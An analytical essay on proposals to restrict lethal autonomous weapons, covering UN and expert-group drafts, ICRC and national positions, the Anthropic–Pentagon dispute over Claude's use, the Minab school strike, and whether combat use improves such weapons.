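The UN General Assembly can act by majority, but its resolutions on autonomous weapons are not binding. In December 2024 it adopted one by 166 votes to 3, with Russia, Belarus and North Korea against. The United States voted for that resolution but against the next one a year later. Such votes show how many governments want rules, but not how strict they want those rules to be.

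Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol at the review conference. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* lists many more supporters, but JURIST describes the 98 as either supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one, which is a weaker commitment.

Other governments explained their positions at a preparatory meeting in September, according to the automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions and wanted each state to choose its own methods of human control. The United States asked for more time to work out how existing law applies, and for voluntary exchanges about national practice. India wanted any rules not to restrict legitimate research and development.

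China supported further rules at that meeting but proposed none. In 2018 it had told the experts that it would support a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but not on developing them. Ukraine did not speak, but its defence ministry runs a platform where companies train models for drones that find targets by themselves.

The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, does not ban them. It requires realistic testing and designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must also approve many of these weapons before formal development and again before fielding, though the Pentagon can waive this review when the military need is urgent. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, calls for updating the Pentagon's definitions because people still disagree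 about what counts as an autonomous weapon.

### Would the proposals limit development?

Supporters of a treaty favour a two-tier approach. The *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025) describes this as prohibitions on some weapons and "restrictions on the design and use of others".

GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the expert group's December draft, shows what such an instrument might contain. States could not use autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war, or weapons whose effects they cannot anticipate and limit. They would also refrain from manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring weapons that cannot comply. That list does not include research and development. States could also keep a few forbidden weapons for training and for developing countermeasures, so their engineers could legally study how these weapons fail.

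Under one of the draft's two clauses on how weapons change, states should ensure that a weapon cannot significantly alter its own mission settings, including through machine learning during the mission, without human intervention. Engineers could still use recordings from the mission to retrain the model before the next flight.

The other clause could slow adaptation without preventing any attacks. It calls for states to review any modification that significantly affects how a weapon identifies, selects or attacks targets. If a review added two weeks to every revision, a drone maker that takes six weeks per revision would complete 19 in three years instead of 26. If the review added six weeks, it would complete 13.

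The experts adopted a weaker text by consensus on 4 September 2026. At the preparatory meeting the following week, Ireland regretted that the group had removed legal reviews of modified weapons from the text, and Brazil listed reliability, predictability and traceability among the other things removed. Austria complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute. The final text still recognises that people must exercise control and judgement.

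The ICRC wants to go further. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes banning states from developing and using autonomous weapons that target people. Other autonomous weapons could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. The title of an earlier ICRC paper, *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* (2026), also shows that it wants to prevent development as well as use. But the proposed words "develop and use" are risky, because a government might argue that it breaks the rule only by doing both. The Biological Weapons Convention avoids this problem by joining its list of forbidden activities with "or".

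| Proposal or policy | Limits on use | Limits on development |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' draft, December 2025 | No use of weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war, or whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit | No manufacture of weapons that cannot comply, and reviews of major modifications, but research stays free |
| Experts' report, September 2026 | Human control and judgement, with weaker prohibitions | Some measures to reduce risk, but no requirement of reliability or predictability |
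| ICRC, August 2026 | No autonomous attacks on people, and attacks only on objects that are military by nature | No development of weapons that target people |
| China, 2018 | No use of fully autonomous weapons | None |
| Russia, 2026 | No new limits | No new limits |
| Pentagon directive, 2023 | Human judgement over the use of force | Realistic testing, and senior approval of many weapons |

### A limit set by a supplier

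A company can also restrict use by refusing to sell its product for certain purposes. In February 2026 the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic over the company's limits on using its AI model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons.

In a public statement on 26 February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defence. He argued that today's most advanced models were not reliable enough to run them, and refused to supply Claude for that use. But he said the company had offered to work with the Pentagon on research to make such systems more reliable, and that the Pentagon had not accepted.

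The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department did not want to use AI to develop autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. But the department insisted on using Anthropic's Claude for all lawful purposes, and said no company would dictate its operational decisions. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then ordered the department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant to keep a company out of military contracts.

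Both the Pentagon and Anthropic said they did not want Claude to run a fully autonomous weapon at that time. They disagreed mainly about who should make that decision. If the Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's terms, it would have lost any combat feedback from such a weapon but gained the company's help in the laboratory. For a weapon that is still unreliable, that exchange might have sped up development.

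Suppliers have more influence over AI than they had over nuclear weapons. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, point out that governments led the development of nuclear weapons, whereas private companies lead the development of AI. But a customer refused by one company can turn to another, unless every capable company sets the same limit. In addition, many drones need only a small recognition model, not a large one like Claude.

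Suppliers may not know whether customers are obeying the limits they set. The US military reportedly used software containing Claude to choose targets in Iran. In June 2026 Amodei said that a human makes the final decision, but that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in a strike that killed children, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026).

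### What developers would lose

If every major power obeyed a ban on autonomous attacks, developers could still learn from drone footage, piloted flights, test ranges and other countries' wars. But they would lose evidence of how a whole system fails without a pilot to correct it, and of the tricks an enemy invents once machines choose their own targets.

The ICRC's proposal would withhold even less, because it would still allow autonomous attacks on tanks and radars. Drones that attack tanks and drones that attack people both have to navigate, resist jamming and steer onto a target, so engineers could learn about most of the forbidden weapon by using the permitted one. They would learn much less about recognising when a soldier is wounded or trying to surrender, the task that worries the ICRC most.

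Developers also need to know how commanders behave when they rely on software. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) warns that commanders may trust these systems too much, which makes failures harder to notice. Suppose software recommends 1,000 targets and 50 are wrong. A careful officer who catches 40 of the mistakes lets 10 through. After months of good recommendations, the same officer might catch only 10 and let 40 through. Mistaken attacks would quadruple even though the software's error rate hadn't changed.

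This problem would still be visible under a ban on autonomous attacks, because it arises in systems that need human approval, but the ban would prevent anyone from seeing how commanders behave in combat when they send out weapons they cannot call back. Exercises can give some idea of this, but Simmons-Edler and colleagues expect teams of people and AI to perform differently in exercises than in combat.

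A force can begin to work out its doctrine without making any autonomous attacks. On 30 September 2026, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the American military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). By early December, the Pentagon had given its staff near-term deadlines for setting up the command, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

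Stephen Rosen considered this kind of peacetime support necessary for major innovation. The two restrictions on use that seem to have held back doctrine covered gas and blinding lasers, weapons that many officers were unenthusiastic about. A military that creates a major command for autonomous warfare is clearly enthusiastic about it, so a ban on use would probably have less effect on its doctrine.

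### What if rivals use the weapons?

A state that obeys a ban may fear that its rivals will use autonomous weapons and learn from doing so. Singapore's delegate argued at the September meeting that a binding treaty would hardly be effective if the states with significant capabilities stayed outside it. Russia has probably already used at least one fully autonomous drone.

Rivals would learn less from using autonomous weapons in combat than this fear suggests. A drone that flies without a radio link may send back no record of its failures. The country under attack can also learn by collecting wreckage and filming the drones, and it remains free to develop countermeasures. If a rival develops a better recognition model, other countries can train models on their own footage without making autonomous attacks.

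Experience from one war can also make a weapon worse in another. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe a weapon whose developers train it on many landscapes but test it only in temperate Europe. If they repeatedly adjust it until it does well there, it may perform worse in tropical or East Asian settings, even ones in its training data. A state that watched the war from outside might learn the general lessons without overfitting its own weapons to that war.

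The objection is more convincing for a country at war with a rival. If Russian drones attack on their own and Ukrainian drones may not, Russia learns which Ukrainian tricks defeat its drones and can revise the drones during the war. Ukraine would learn how to defend itself, but not how Russian soldiers would respond to autonomous Ukrainian drones. A small advantage could matter a great deal to a country fighting for its survival. Poland and its neighbours left the landmine convention because they feared a war with Russia, and Ukraine, which is already fighting one, would have a stronger reason to reject a ban on autonomous attacks.

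The belief that combat experience is indispensable can itself be dangerous. Simmons-Edler and colleagues worry that governments unsure how well AI weapons work will overinvest in them and look for conflicts in which to test them. If each government expects its rivals to do so, each has a reason to go first, although all might prefer that nobody did.

### Does use make weapons safer for civilians?

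Some governments believe that autonomous weapons could spare civilians. Russia told the September meeting that these weapons could significantly reduce the kinds of harm that the laws of war address. On this view, restraint harms civilians by keeping weapons inaccurate. Combat recordings can indeed help a drone recognise a tank correctly, which makes it less likely to hit a bus.

But an accurate weapon may still attack the wrong place. In the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026, a strike on a school in Minab killed about 120 children, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). American forces were using Maven, a system built by Palantir that helps staff find and choose targets. Maven is not an autonomous weapon, so a ban on autonomous attacks would not have prevented its use.

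Accounts of AI's role in the Minab strike differ. Newsweek describes press reports in which American officials blamed ignored warnings, outdated intelligence and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Both could be right if the software worked as designed but staff gave it old information or trusted its results without checking them.

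Newsweek also reports that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. Each check could have taken longer than that, because a military can check many targets at once and staff may have prepared some of them before the war. If 50 teams shared the work equally, each would have had about 72 minutes per target. The total therefore shows how much pressure the system could put on its users, but we can't tell from it how long anyone spent on the school.

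The strike is a good test of the claim that use makes weapons better at sparing civilians, because it should have produced an important lesson. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, almost nine months after the war began. Its staff and contractors may have seen them, and may already have changed the software or how staff update maps. Designers elsewhere, including those in allied countries, had no official account to learn from, so they could not tell whether to improve the database, the software or the training of the people who approve strikes.

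If the reports of outdated intelligence are correct, better recognition of tanks would not have saved the children. Better terminal guidance might only have made the missile more likely to hit the building. Such a strike would count as a success in a record of how often missiles land where their crews aim them. Evidence of the failure has to come from people who know what was in the building, and an army may have little contact with them during a war.

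The ICRC raises a similar problem with objects that are only temporarily military. A civilian bus may carry soldiers in the morning and children in the afternoon. A model trained on the morning's video would recognise the bus correctly in the afternoon and still select an unlawful target. More combat footage would not solve this, because the bus looks the same both times.

Despite Minab, a military that publishes its mistakes and corrects their causes might well make its weapons more discriminating through use. The December 2025 draft called for states to have "effective internal mechanisms" to investigate and report possible violations involving autonomous weapons. Internal reporting could help the state that made the mistake, but other designers would learn nothing unless that state shared the results.

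### Is it already too late?

Ukraine's allies, Russian developers and private buyers already have combat footage, so a ban on autonomous attacks is too late to stop recognition models from improving. An earlier ban might not have stopped this either, because most of the footage comes from drones with human pilots.

Even if a ban did not slow research, it would protect people from attacks that no human has chosen. It could also keep developers from gathering some evidence that nobody yet has much of, such as how thousands of autonomous drones behave against a prepared enemy. Footage from 2026 may also be a poor guide to combat in 2030.

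Governments would find a ban on autonomous attacks harder to verify than most earlier restrictions on use. A gas attack leaves evidence in its victims' bodies, but a destroyed tank looks the same whether a person or a program chose to attack it. Fujimoto and Benz compare AI with two Soviet missiles that were identical on the outside, only one of which was banned. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons their warheads emitted. No comparable measurement exists for AI, and current methods for examining the inside of a model are inconclusive.

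The experts' definition would make checking somewhat easier. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, their chair explained on the last day of the talks in September that a weapon counts as autonomous because of what it can do, not because of its purpose or main function. Investigators would not need to prove whether an operator chose a particular target. They could examine a captured drone, as Ukrainian specialists did with the V2U, and determine whether it could find and attack targets without an operator.

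Some drones can either search for their own targets or be controlled by a pilot. Under this definition, they are autonomous weapons even when a pilot controls them. Compliance with a rule that forbids only their autonomous use would depend on a software setting that outsiders cannot see. A ban on the capability would be easier to check on captured drones, but governments would be much less likely to accept it because it would also cover many drones that armies already use with pilots.

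### How early use creates demand

Armies may find it harder to give up autonomous weapons once they have used them. A brigade that relies on them changes its training and may need fewer pilots. Companies build factories to make them, and officers who have succeeded with them gain influence over future budgets. A restriction is therefore more likely to succeed if it comes before armies depend on a weapon, as the ban on blinding lasers did, even if most of the technology already exists.

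The talks provide some evidence that states with a stake in autonomous weapons resist limits on them. Turkey, whose arms industry makes the Kargu attack drone, joined the consensus in September with a reservation. Its delegate said the report should not affect legitimate research, development or industrial activities, and should not require states to share source code or training data. Turkey also opposes using the group's work as a step towards a binding treaty.

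This is only a correlation, because states that expect to need a weapon are more likely both to build it and to oppose a ban. Early use could still strengthen their commitment. Once a weapon has been used in combat, its supporters can point to targets it destroyed instead of relying on forecasts, while its failures may be secret or hard to find.

Delay can have the opposite effect if it gives officials time to discover that a weapon is less useful than they expected. But the two-year mandate that governments agreed in November does not require anyone to stop using autonomous weapons while the experts write, so armies could come to depend on these weapons before there are any rules.

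### Who pays for the learning?

People who live where an autonomous weapon is first used in combat suffer much of the harm from its early mistakes, though they never consented to this. Fixing those mistakes may benefit only the army that attacked them, or civilians in some later war. Today's rules on medical research would not let scientists test a drug on people who had no chance to refuse, even if the results might save others.

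A defender of early use could reply that using the weapons early would save more lives in the end. Suppose that human pilots hit the wrong target in 2 per cent of attacks. An autonomous weapon begins at 4 per cent and improves steadily to 1 per cent over its first 2,000 attacks. It averages 2.5 per cent over that period, so it makes 50 mistakes where pilots would have made 40. After that, it makes 10 fewer mistakes than pilots in every 1,000 attacks, so the next 1,000 attacks make up for the early harm and every later attack adds to the benefit.

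The result changes if the enemy keeps adapting. Suppose that new camouflage appears after every 2,000 attacks and returns the weapon's error rate to 4 per cent, while the pilots' rate stays the same. The weapon then makes 10 more mistakes than pilots in every cycle and never makes up for the early harm. In practice, camouflage would confuse pilots too, and the weapon would keep some of its improvement. But the case for early use still depends on the lessons from combat remaining useful.

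The case also depends on whether developers could have learned the same lessons without harming anyone. For example, they could run target-selection software in the background of piloted flights. To show with 90 per cent confidence that the software chooses a wrong target no more than once in 1,000 decisions, a government would need 2,302 decisions in a row without a mistake, by the same formula that gives the number of weapon tests. If the software confuses a school bus with a troop carrier during these flights, an engineer records the error and the pilot doesn't attack the bus, whereas the same mistake in an autonomous attack could kill everyone on board.

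Exposing civilians to harm is hard to justify when developers could learn the same lessons without doing so. The argument for early use is strongest for failures that appear only when a drone flies autonomously against a real enemy. Even for these, developers could begin by letting unarmed drones choose their own routes over a test range while an opposing team tries to fool them. Such tests would still miss tricks that only a wartime enemy would invent, so a ban on autonomous attacks would leave some failures undiscovered.
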